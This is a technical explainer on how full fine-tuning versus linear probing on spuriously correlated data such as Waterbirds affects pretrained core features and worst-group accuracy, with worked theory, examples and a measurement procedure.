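# How full fine-tuning on spuriously correlated data affects pretrained core features

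## Fine-tuning, linear probing and spurious correlations

Fine-tuning takes a neural network trained on one task and adapts it to another, usually with far less data than was used in the original training, called pretraining. For images, a common starting point is ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. For text, it is often BERT, a language model pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. Both networks have already learned to detect many properties of their inputs, and fine-tuning can reuse these detectors instead of building new ones from a few thousand examples.

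The training data for the new task may contain a shortcut, though. Suppose the task is to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and nearly all the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them. A network that detects water will score almost as well on those pictures as one that detects the right kind of bird. Researchers have disagreed about how training on such data affects the bird detectors the network already had, and about how much of the later error on pictures such as a duck in a forest comes from that training rather than from an earlier weakness.

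### The two parts of a network, and two ways to adapt it

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor is every layer except the last, and it turns an input into a vector of numbers, the features. The head is the last layer. It is linear, which means that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole predictor as

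$$f(x) = v^{\top} g_B(x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $g_B(x)$ is the vector of features, $B$ stands for the weights of the extractor and $v$ for the weights of the head. In a task with two classes, the sign of $f(x)$ decides between them. Because the head only adds, it can use a property of the input only if some weighted sum of the features tracks that property.

Pretraining gives the extractor its starting value $B_0$. The pretrained head is normally useless for the new task because it sorts inputs into the old task's classes, so the practitioner replaces it with a new head $v$, typically with random weights. There are then two standard ways to train the model. Linear probing keeps the extractor at $B_0$ and trains only $v$, which for a classification task amounts to logistic regression on fixed vectors. Full fine-tuning trains both $v$ and $B$ by gradient descent, starting $B$ at $B_0$.

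Either procedure needs something to minimise, and the default is the average loss over the training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ is from its label $y_i$. This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. The term names the objective and leaves open which weights move, so a linear probe can be an ERM model too. In papers on spurious correlations, however, "the ERM model" usually means a pretrained network after full fine-tuning on the average loss, and readers who come from the literature on transfer learning can miss that the two fields are often talking about the same procedure.

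### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature is a property of the input that defines the label, such as the bird in a picture to be classified by bird type. A spurious feature, such as the background, correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built a dataset around this pair of features called Waterbirds, which has become the usual test case.

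The Waterbirds dataset was made by cutting birds out of photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and the other 5% appear on the opposite one.

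Label and background together divide the pictures into four groups. In general a group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, and a minority group is one in which the usual pairing is broken. The training set of Waterbirds has 4,795 images:

| Group | Training images | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | majority |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | minority |
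| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | minority |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | majority |

Some papers attach these sizes to the wrong groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same reversal in its table. Both orders satisfy the 95% rule, so it cannot show which is right. But Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images, and the other three sizes follow by arithmetic. The four numbers may have been copied between papers as a list without group labels. *ExMap* (2024) codes landbirds and land as 0, and under that coding the list 3,498, 184, 56, 1,057 matches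 the correct groups in the order 00, 01, 10, 11.

Class frequency matters when comparing results across groups, because landbirds make up 77% of the training set. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the class frequency push the prediction towards "landbird", while for a landbird on water only the background pushes it towards the wrong class.

Average accuracy hides all of this. A rule that looked at nothing but the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every single image in the two minority groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups:

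$$\min_{g}\; P\big(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{example belongs to group } g\big).$$

The background rule scores zero on worst-group accuracy. Estimating this measure precisely requires enough minority examples, so Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets. When they report average test accuracy, they weight the groups by their shares in the training set, so published averages on Waterbirds can be high even when worst-group accuracy is poor. They also warn that practitioners may not have a balanced validation set, because one set aside from the collected data will be as skewed as the rest.

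### Why ordinary training leans on the background

The ERM objective equals the sum of the groups' mean losses, each weighted by the group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, a little over 1%, so doing badly on them barely increases the objective.

A large network can drive its loss on those 56 pictures to nearly zero by memorising them one by one, and keep using the background for everything else. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, use a simulation to study when this happens. Each artificial input has core coordinates, which equal the label (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$, and spurious coordinates, which equal the spurious attribute (+1 or −1) plus noise of variance $\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$. How strongly the data favour the spurious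 feature depends on the fraction of examples in majority groups and on the ratio $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}/\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}$, which is large when the spurious feature is the less noisy of the two. If both are high, a model that relies on the spurious feature has fewer examples to memorise than a model that relies on the noisy core feature.

That explanation depends on noise, and the same researchers point out that it may not apply to every case. A model can favor a spurious feature over a perfectly reliable core feature because the core feature is more complicated. For example, telling a grebe from other birds by its shape is presumably harder than telling a lake from a forest, regardless of noise.

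### Three other datasets

Three more benchmarks come up again and again beside Waterbirds.

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, with gender as the spurious feature. About 94% of the blond faces are women's, leaving 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence are correlated with contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs, contains those in which the second sentence has a negation word but follows from the first.

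CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a classifier labels as toxic or non-toxic. Its spurious feature is the mention of a group of people, such as women, Muslims or white people, because such mentions are more common in toxic comments. Worst-group results on CivilComments are not always comparable. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) merges eight such identities into one yes-or-no attribute, while Kirichenko and colleagues take the worst result among 16 overlapping groups.

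The correlations in these three datasets were already in the data, not added artificially. The group imbalance is also less regular than in Waterbirds. In CelebA, for example, the correlation pairs women with blond hair and men with other hair colors. Of the two groups that go against this pairing, only blond men are rare, since women without blond hair make up 44% of the data.

### A fault in the features or a fault in the head

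A fine-tuned model may do badly on a minority group because its representation no longer encodes the core feature, or because the representation still encodes it well but the head gives it too little weight.

A toy example shows how a model can misclassify minority groups even when its features are good. Suppose the extractor outputs two numbers: $c$, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $b$, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. The head computes $c + 2b$ and predicts "waterbird" when the sum is positive. It classifies both majority groups correctly, with sums of +3 for waterbirds on water and −3 for landbirds on land. But a waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1 and a landbird on water gets −1 + 2 = +1, so both minority groups are misclassified. A new head that computes $c + 0b$ classifies all four groups correctly without any change to the extractor.

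Now suppose that training has reduced $c$ to zero for every picture. The head then receives (0, −1) for both a waterbird on land and a landbird on land. It must give both the same answer whatever its weights, so it gets one of them wrong even after refitting. If the features are noisy but have the same distribution in both groups, the accuracies on the two groups add up to 100%, so worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

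Real networks fall between these extremes and can have both faults. The core feature may survive in a weaker or noisier form, in which case a new head recovers only part of the loss. It may also survive in a form that no weighted sum can extract. For a model with a linear head, that counts as a fault in the features, even though a more complex classifier might still find the information.

Linear probing trains only the head $v$ and leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so any weakness in the features must come from pretraining. After full fine-tuning, a weakness may come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning itself. But if the background is spuriously correlated with the label in the training images, ERM can put just as much weight on the background when it trains only $v$ as when it trains the whole network.

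Repairing the head takes little compute. One passes a set of held-out examples through the extractor once, stores the resulting vectors and fits a logistic regression to them. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the fitting takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for a dataset of 1.2 million images. But the held-out examples must not show the same correlation, or the new head will relearn the old weights, and finding such examples usually means that somebody has to label backgrounds as well as birds.

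A fault in the features takes more work to correct. Fixing it requires retraining from the pretrained weights, or from a better pretrained network, with different data, a limit on how far the weights may move, or a different objective. The best-known such objective is group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. In its standard form, it requires a group label for every training example, and tuning it takes several complete training runs. Someone who receives the adapted model without the original checkpoint or the training data may be unable to do any of this. They also cannot tell from worst-group accuracy alone which of the two faults the model has.

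### Two views from 2022

Two papers from the same year give different explanations. Kumar and colleagues blame the updating of the feature extractor. They argue that full fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features because it changes them only along directions that occur in the training data, so a head fitted to the changed features no longer suits the unchanged ones. They prove this for a simple linear network. Linear probing avoids the problem, but its features never adapt to the new task.

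Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ERM leaves the core features largely intact, even in models whose predictions depend heavily on the background, and that poor worst-group accuracy comes from the weights of the last layer. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), fits a new head on held-out data with groups of equal size. Much earlier work had attributed poor worst-group accuracy to poor representations and concluded that the whole network needed special training.

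The two positions are compatible because they are claims about different tests. Kumar and colleagues evaluate an extractor together with the head trained alongside it, on inputs from a new distribution, such as sketches after training on photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues discard that head before evaluating the extractor, and their minority groups are rare in training rather than absent, except in some experiments where they deliberately remove them. An extractor could fail the first test and pass the second. If fine-tuning shifts the features of birds on water and hardly changes those of birds on land, the original head may misclassify the birds on land, while a new head fitted on both still separates ducks from sparrows.

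"Intact" here also means intact relative to other fine-tuned networks. In their main experiments on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues compare networks trained on skewed pictures with networks trained on balanced pictures or on birds without any background, all of them fully fine-tuned. If fine-tuning itself weakened something the pretrained extractor had, every network could share the loss, and the comparison would not reveal it.

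## Why training all weights can damage core features

One reason to suspect such a shared loss comes from a network small enough to solve on paper. In their theory, Kumar and colleagues replace the deep extractor with a single matrix $B$, so that the prediction becomes

$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x.$$

The input $x$ has $d$ coordinates, $B$ turns it into $k$ features, and $v$ holds the $k$ weights of the head. The labels are numbers and the loss is the squared error. This network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, which a single layer could also do. But the second layer changes the path gradient descent takes, and so determines which solution training reaches when several fit the training data equally well.

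### Features move only along the training data

Write the $n$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels as a vector $Y$. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the extractor is

$$\nabla_B \hat{L} = 2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X.$$

For a single example, this reduces to $2\,(\text{prediction} - \text{label})\,v\,x^{\top}$, so every row of the update is a multiple of the input $x$. Over the whole training set, each row of $B$ moves by a weighted sum of the training inputs.

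If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so the gradient does not change $Bu$, and the features for $u$ keep their pretrained values throughout training. Meanwhile, the features of the training inputs change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. No single head can correct an uneven stretch, whereas a smaller head would compensate everywhere if training stretched the features equally in all directions.

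### A lower bound on the error

Their main result, Theorem 3.3, puts a floor under the error of full fine-tuning on a new test distribution. It assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it holds at every time $t$ during training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^{\perp})}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\!\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\big)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

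| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_{\text{ood}}(t)$ | mean squared error on the test distribution at time $t$ |
| $\Sigma$, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ | the matrix $E[xx^{\top}]$ of the test inputs, and its smallest singular value, which is zero if the test inputs miss some direction entirely |
| $S^{\perp}$ | all directions at right angles to the training inputs |
| $R_0$ | the input directions to which the pretrained features respond |
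| $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^{\perp})$ | how far $R_0$ reaches into $S^{\perp}$: the length left over when one projects the worst-placed unit vector of $R_0$ onto $S^{\perp}$ |
| $B_\star$, $v_\star$, $w_\star$ | the ideal extractor, the ideal head, and the weights $B_\star^{\top}v_\star$ that they give to the inputs |
| $\varphi^2$ | the alignment error of the starting head $v_0$, equal to $\lvert (v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2 \rvert$ |
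| $\epsilon$ | a limit on the distance between the pretrained extractor $B_0$ and the ideal one, after the best rotation |

The theorem requires good pretrained features, because the bound falls below zero and is useless when $\epsilon$ is large. It also requires test data with components outside the span of the training data. The training inputs must span $m < d-k$ dimensions, so that enough directions remain unseen. Kumar and colleagues have in mind about 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 of them spanned by the training data, and 100 features.

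The proof rests on a quantity that gradient flow conserves:

$$v v^{\top} - B B^{\top} = \text{constant}.$$

The head and the extractor therefore cannot grow independently. Suppose the network were accurate everywhere at some point in training. Its features in the unseen directions are still the pretrained ones, so the head would have to be close to $v_\star$ for the network to be accurate there. A head that starts at zero or at random is normally far from $v_\star$, so it must have changed a lot. By the conservation law, the extractor must also have changed a lot, and it can change only along the training data. A head close to $v_\star$ applied to those altered features gives wrong predictions on the training data. At every point in training, the network is therefore wrong either on the training data or in the unseen directions, so stopping early does not help.

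Linear probing avoids this damage because it trains only the head and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. As those features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of probing's test error to fine-tuning's approaches zero outside the training distribution. Fine-tuning has lower error on the training distribution because no head can fit the training data exactly when the features are imperfect, while full fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

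### An example with two features

The following example is an illustration made for this text. Each input consists of a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$, both $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is $c$. In the training data $c$ and $s$ always agree. The extractor outputs a single number,

$$h = b_c\,c + b_s\,s,$$

and pretraining has left it at $b_c = 1$ and $b_s = 0$, so the pretrained feature is exactly $c$. The prediction is $vh$.

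The feature equals $p = b_c + b_s$ on a majority example with $c = s = 1$, and $q = b_c - b_s$ on a minority example with $c = 1$ and $s = -1$. Both $p$ and $q$ start at 1. Since the training data contain only majority examples, the training loss is $(vp - 1)^2$.

Linear probing keeps $p$ at 1 and moves $v$ to 1. It predicts $c$, which is right on majority and minority examples alike.

Full fine-tuning changes $b_c$ and $b_s$ by equal amounts, because $c$ and $s$ are equal in every training example. Their difference $q$ therefore stays at 1, while $p$ is free to move. The conserved quantity is $v^2 - b_c^2 - b_s^2$, and since $b_c^2 + b_s^2 = (p^2 + q^2)/2$, it can also be written as $v^2 - (p^2+1)/2$. With a head that starts at zero its value is $-1$, which gives

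$$v^2 = \frac{p^2 - 1}{2}$$

at all times. Training ends when $vp = 1$. Putting $v = 1/p$ into the equation gives $p^4 - p^2 - 2 = 0$, so $p^2 = 2$. The feature ends at $1.207c + 0.207s$, the head at 0.707, and the prediction at

$$0.854\,c + 0.146\,s.$$

A majority example with $c = 1$ scores 1, the correct value, but a minority example scores $0.854 - 0.146 = 0.707$. The sign is still right, so a classifier would label the minority example correctly, but with a smaller margin. A new head cannot restore the pretrained feature. With only one feature, refitting the head just rescales $h$, which is 1.414 on the majority example and 1 on the minority one, and no single factor turns both into 1. The best factor on balanced data is 0.805, which gives scores of 1.138 and 0.805.

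For this case the theorem's bound is fairly tight. On test data with all four groups of equal size, it puts the root-mean-square error at no less than 0.177, and the actual value is 0.207. (Two inputs and one feature do not quite satisfy $m < d - k$, but adding a third input that is always zero in training does, and leaves the numbers as they are.)

A head that starts at $-1$ does far more harm. The conserved quantity is now 0, so $v^2 = (p^2+1)/2$. Since $v^2$ is always at least one half, $v$ can't cross zero and stays negative, so $p$ must change sign to reach $vp = 1$. Solving as before gives $p^2 = 1$, hence $p = -1$ and $v = -1$. Together with $q = 1$, this gives $b_c = 0$ and $b_s = -1$, so the extractor no longer contains the core feature.

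| Training | Final feature | Final prediction | Score of a minority example with $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | $c$ | $c$ | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | $1.207c + 0.207s$ | $0.854c + 0.146s$ | 0.707 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at $-1$ | $-s$ | $s$ | $-1$ |

Every minority example is now on the wrong side, and no new head can correct this. Yet the theorem's bound is zero, because the alignment error $\varphi^2$ compares squares, so a head of $-1$ counts as perfectly aligned with the ideal head of $+1$. A starting head of $+1$ would do no damage, because the loss would be zero from the start and the weights wouldn't change. Since the bound is zero for both heads, a zero bound does not guarantee that the features are safe.

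Spare features, which the example lacks, can keep the core feature recoverable. Suppose the extractor held two copies of $c$ and the head started with a different weight on each. Fine-tuning would turn them into $h_1 = c + g_1(c+s)$ and $h_2 = c + g_2(c+s)$ with $g_1 \neq g_2$. The original head could still misjudge minority examples, but a new head could recover the core feature exactly, because $g_2h_1 - g_1h_2 = (g_2 - g_1)\,c$. Recovery is worse when $g_1$ and $g_2$ are nearly equal, because the new head needs very large weights, which magnify any noise in the features.

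### Agreement in 95% of the examples

In Waterbirds, 5% of the training pictures break the pairing of bird and background, so the direction in which they disagree is rare but not absent. If $c$ and $s$ agree 95% of the time, the training loss of the example becomes

$$0.95\,(vp-1)^2 + 0.05\,(vq-1)^2.$$

The feature value $q$ of the minority examples now also receives a gradient, with a weight of 0.05 compared with 0.95 for the majority examples. The input variances have the same 1-to-19 ratio, with 0.1 along the direction in which $c$ and $s$ differ and 1.9 along the direction in which they agree.

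Training from a zero head then has two phases. The fast phase ends close to the earlier solution, with a minority score of about 0.7. In the slow phase, the remaining error on minority examples gradually removes the spurious feature. The loss reaches zero only when the prediction is exactly $c$, and the corresponding feature is $1.272c$, a scaled-up copy of the pretrained feature. Even the head that started at $-1$ recovers, with a final feature of $-c$. With noiseless labels, a 95% correlation therefore slows the learning of the core feature but does not prevent it if training continues long enough.

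In practice, training may not reach the solution that uses only the core feature. A practitioner may stop in the fast phase, when the average loss is already low, or may penalise large weights. In linear regression on these inputs, a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of the weight vector shrinks the weights by 5% along the fast direction and by half along the slow one. The solution is then $0.725c + 0.225s$, and minority examples score 0.5 even after infinite training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a general version of this effect, in which reliance on the spurious feature depends on how much of that feature the core feature leaves unexplained (a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ here) and on how simple the spurious feature is, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance.

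The example treats $c$ and $s$ as equally easy to detect, which makes real networks look better than they are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses early training in a linearised approximation of a neural network. In this approximation, the spurious part of the network grows faster than the core part if the spurious signal is stronger than the core signal even after a discount for the cases where it disagrees with the label. At 95% agreement the discount factor is 0.9, so the spurious part would grow faster if its signal were more than about 11% stronger than the core signal.

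A core feature can also be too complicated to learn from the available examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a core feature that depends on whether two parts of the input differ, so neither part is informative alone. The spurious feature is simpler, since a weighted sum can detect it. Stochastic gradient descent learns the spurious feature first, and the analysis uses too few examples for it to learn the core feature while the spurious one is present. A pretrained network may have an advantage because it may already contain the core feature and only need to keep it.

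### When the core feature is the noisier one

None of this makes the spurious feature a permanent part of the best solution. Noise in the labels can. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a two-layer linear network with a core input $x_1$ and a spurious input $x_2$. In training, the data arise as follows:

$$y = x_1\beta + \epsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_2 = y\,\gamma^{\top} + \epsilon_{\text{spu}}.$$

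The core input determines the label $y$ up to an error of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, called the core noise. The spurious input $x_2$ is a copy of the label with an error of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ in each coordinate, called the spurious noise. The vectors $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have length 1. At test time, $x_2$ contains only noise.

During training the network thus has two imperfect measurements of the same label, and to minimise its error it weights them by their precision. The share of the core measurement in the best predictor is

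$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

If core noise is absent, $\alpha$ is 1 and the spurious input receives no weight, which is why the previous example recovered. If the two noises are equal, the network relies on both inputs equally, even with unlimited data and training time.

Ye and colleagues then refit the head on test data. Suppose that the extractor has learned only the mixture. The core part now carries a fraction $\alpha$ of the signal, so the new head must scale it up by $1/\alpha$, and this scales up the useless $x_2$ as well. The added noise raises the test error from its optimum $\eta_{\text{core}}^2/2$ by a factor of

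$$1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

When core noise is smaller than spurious noise, their Theorem 1 gives this factor as an upper bound, apart from a term that shrinks with training time. If core noise is half the spurious noise (in standard deviations), the error after refitting is at most 25% above the optimum. When core noise is larger, Theorem 2 shows that the excess error is at least half the ratio $\eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, times a factor of at most 1 that depends on the learned weights. ERM therefore learns the core feature well enough for a new head only if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one.

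For example, suppose the recorded label is the core feature $c$ with 10% of the signs flipped, and the spurious feature $s$ agrees with the recorded label 95% of the time. The best linear predictor is then $0.316c + 0.673s$. It follows $s$ when the two features disagree, and longer training only brings the network closer to this predictor.

To test the condition on deep networks, Ye and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, trained on data with deliberately flipped labels, and refitted the head before and after training. One dataset, Dominoes, stacks a CIFAR-10 photograph (the core feature) on top of a handwritten MNIST digit (the spurious feature). They tested 25 combinations of core and spurious noise, with each ranging from 0 to 20%. When core noise was lower than spurious noise, training improved accuracy with the refitted head by 6.7 percentage points. As core noise grew, the gain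 turned into a loss of up to 12 points.

On Waterbirds, where spurious noise is 5%, core noise lowered accuracy much more after full fine-tuning than with a frozen extractor. A head on the principal components of the frozen pretrained features reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.2% with clean labels and 93.1% with 10% core noise. After full fine-tuning, the refitted head's accuracy fell from 95.0% with clean labels to 87.6% with 10% core noise. Both heads were fitted to equally noisy labels, so the loss must come from the extractor. Training was already harmful at 6% core noise, just above the spurious noise level.

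CelebA fits the theory less neatly. Ye and colleagues removed examples to reduce its spurious noise from 42% to 6%, yet fine-tuning with 10% core noise still gave a gain of 0.5 points, down from 2.5 with clean labels. The gain shrinks as the theory predicts, but it does not become a loss once core noise exceeds spurious noise. This is not very surprising, since the theorems concern a linear network trained from random weights on infinite data. The accuracies also come from a simpler grouping than usual because, with unreliable labels, the researchers balanced their refitting data over two groups defined by the spurious feature alone.

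### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues support their theorem with different data. They adapted pretrained image models to six training sets and tested them on ten sets of images from other sources. Most of the models were ResNet-50 networks pretrained with MoCo-v2, which learns from unlabelled images, or CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. They chose each method's settings using validation data from the training distribution. Across the six training distributions, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On the ten shifted test sets, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%.

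| Training data | Test data | Fine-tuning (%) | Probing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, similar classes from another source | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | new subtypes of the same 30 categories | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | new subtypes of the same 17 animals | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
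| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close replica | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to be hard | 27.8 | 45.7 |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten test sets, and the two exceptions are the close replicas, as the theory would predict. Most of the average gap of 7 points comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and over the other seven sets the gap averages little more than 1 point. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also less accurate than probing on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so there was no trade-off between the two distributions. The researchers suspect this was because DomainNet's training set is small, at about 20,000 examples.

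They also checked three more specific predictions. The first was that stopping early would not close the gap. When they chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, which no practitioner could do, fine-tuning rose to an average of 61.3% and probing to 67.1%. However, fine-tuning overtook probing on the satellite images and came within 1 point of it on STL.

The second prediction was that fine-tuning would move the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved a picture's feature vector by an average distance of 0.0188 if the picture came from the training distribution and 0.0167 if it showed a new subtype. The difference is small, though well outside the error bars of 0.0001. In the linear model, features in unseen directions do not move at all, but here the features of unfamiliar pictures moved nearly 90% as far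 as those of familiar ones. Bears of different species share most of their visual properties, so their pictures are far from orthogonal.

The third prediction was that the advantage of probing would depend on good pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with an older model, MoCo-v1, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. This time fine-tuning was more accurate than probing on both the new subtypes (71% against 66%) and the familiar ones (96% against 92%).

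Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) repeated part of this comparison in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, with mixed results. Probing again did much better than fine-tuning on the shifted versions of Living-17 (81.2% against 71.7%) and DomainNet (80.1% against 45.2%). But after training on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning did better on both test sets, including STL. They also measured the similarity between the feature extractors before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means no change, and got 0.68 for CIFAR-10, 0.61 for DomainNet and 0.78 for Living-17. The features therefore changed more on CIFAR-10 than on Living-17, even though the change helped on CIFAR-10. A practitioner can't tell from the amount of change alone whether the core feature has suffered. Trivedi and colleagues propose a bias towards simple features as a second cause, and suspect that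 the model learned a shortcut when fine-tuned on DomainNet.

In all ten shifts, the test images differ from the training images in style, location or subtype. No one labelled spurious features in them, and the accuracies are averages over whole test sets, so none of the shifts is a worst-group benchmark like Waterbirds. The experiments also kept the trained head, so a low score could come from the features or the head.

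### Distortion without unseen directions

More recent theory shows that features can deteriorate even if the training data cover every direction. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a nonlinear network whose hidden units output a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The pretrained network has all but one of the features the new task needs, and fine-tuning has to learn the missing one.

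Boursier and Flammarion simulated a network that starts with 20 correct features and lacks one. It has 500 inputs and trains on 4,000 random examples, enough to span the whole input space. But the hidden layer has 21 × 500 = 10,500 weights, so many different settings fit those examples. Full fine-tuning reached almost zero training loss but damaged the old features. The researchers measured this damage by fitting a new head for the pretraining task and recording its error, so the error comes from the features rather than from a poorly matched head.

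The cause is overfitting rather than a lack of training data in some direction. The simulation contains no spurious feature, so it suggests that the size of the fine-tuning set matters even without a shortcut. The damage also depends on how fast the layers train relative to each other. The old features stay intact in the limit where the head adapts infinitely faster than the extractor. The proof assumes that the features are orthogonal and that the input dimension is large compared with the square of the number of features.

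*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about the size of the weights. It studies diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own path through the network, with one weight in each of two layers. Gradient flow again conserves a difference of squares, here separately for each path. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) also finds that this conserved imbalance between the layers shapes the solution fine-tuning reaches.

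For Anguita and colleagues, the outcome depends on the scale of the weights before pretraining and on the scale of the new head. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training selects the one with the smallest penalty, and the scales determine the penalty. In one limit it is

$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{\lvert \beta_i^{\text{pre}}\rvert},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the weight that the fine-tuned network gives to input $i$ and $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ the weight it had after pretraining. Inputs that mattered in pretraining are cheap to use again. If the new head starts with very large weights, the penalty becomes the plain sum of $\beta_i^2$, and fine-tuning proceeds as though pretraining had never happened.

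Their paper does not deal with spurious features, but the two penalties lead to very different solutions when $c$ and $s$ always agree. Fitting the fine-tuning data requires only that the two weights add up to 1. Under the first penalty, the network divides this total in proportion to the pretrained weights. An extractor that used only $c$ keeps using only $c$, and minority examples score 1. If the pretrained weights were in a ratio of 4 to 1, the result is $0.8c + 0.2s$ and minority examples score 0.6. An extractor pretrained on ImageNet is likely to resemble the 4-to-1 case, since it has learned to detect water as well as birds. Under the second penalty, the network splits the weight evenly, and minority examples score 0 regardless of the pretrained weights.

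Anguita and colleagues found some evidence for the role of the head, or final layer, in a deep network. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Shrinking the head's weights before fine-tuning improved test accuracy when the number of training examples was moderate. The training and test images came from the same distribution, so it remains open whether starting with smaller head weights would also protect minority groups.

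## How to measure what adaptation did to worst-group accuracy

Someone who has the pretrained checkpoint, the biased training data and a small held-out set with equal groups can separate faults in the features from faults in the head. The procedure needs four worst-group accuracies, all on the same test set. They combine two extractors with two kinds of training data for the head:

| Features | Head trained on the biased data | Head refitted on group-balanced held-out data |
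|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | (1) the fully fine-tuned model as trained | (3) the fine-tuned features with a new head |
| Pretrained, untouched | (2) a linear probe | (4) the pretrained features with a new head |

Three differences between these numbers matter:

- (3) − (1) is the loss due to the head. The features are the same in both, so only the weights of the last layer can explain the gap.
- (3) − (4) is the net change in the features. A negative value means that fine-tuning damaged the core feature, as far as a linear head can tell.
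- (1) − (2) is what a practitioner without balanced data gains or loses by fine-tuning instead of probing. Kumar and colleagues made this comparison on their ten shifted test sets, though in average accuracy and not worst-group accuracy.

Writing $A_1$ to $A_4$ for the four numbers, the differences fit together as

$$A_1 - A_2 = (A_3 - A_4) + (A_4 - A_2) - (A_3 - A_1).$$

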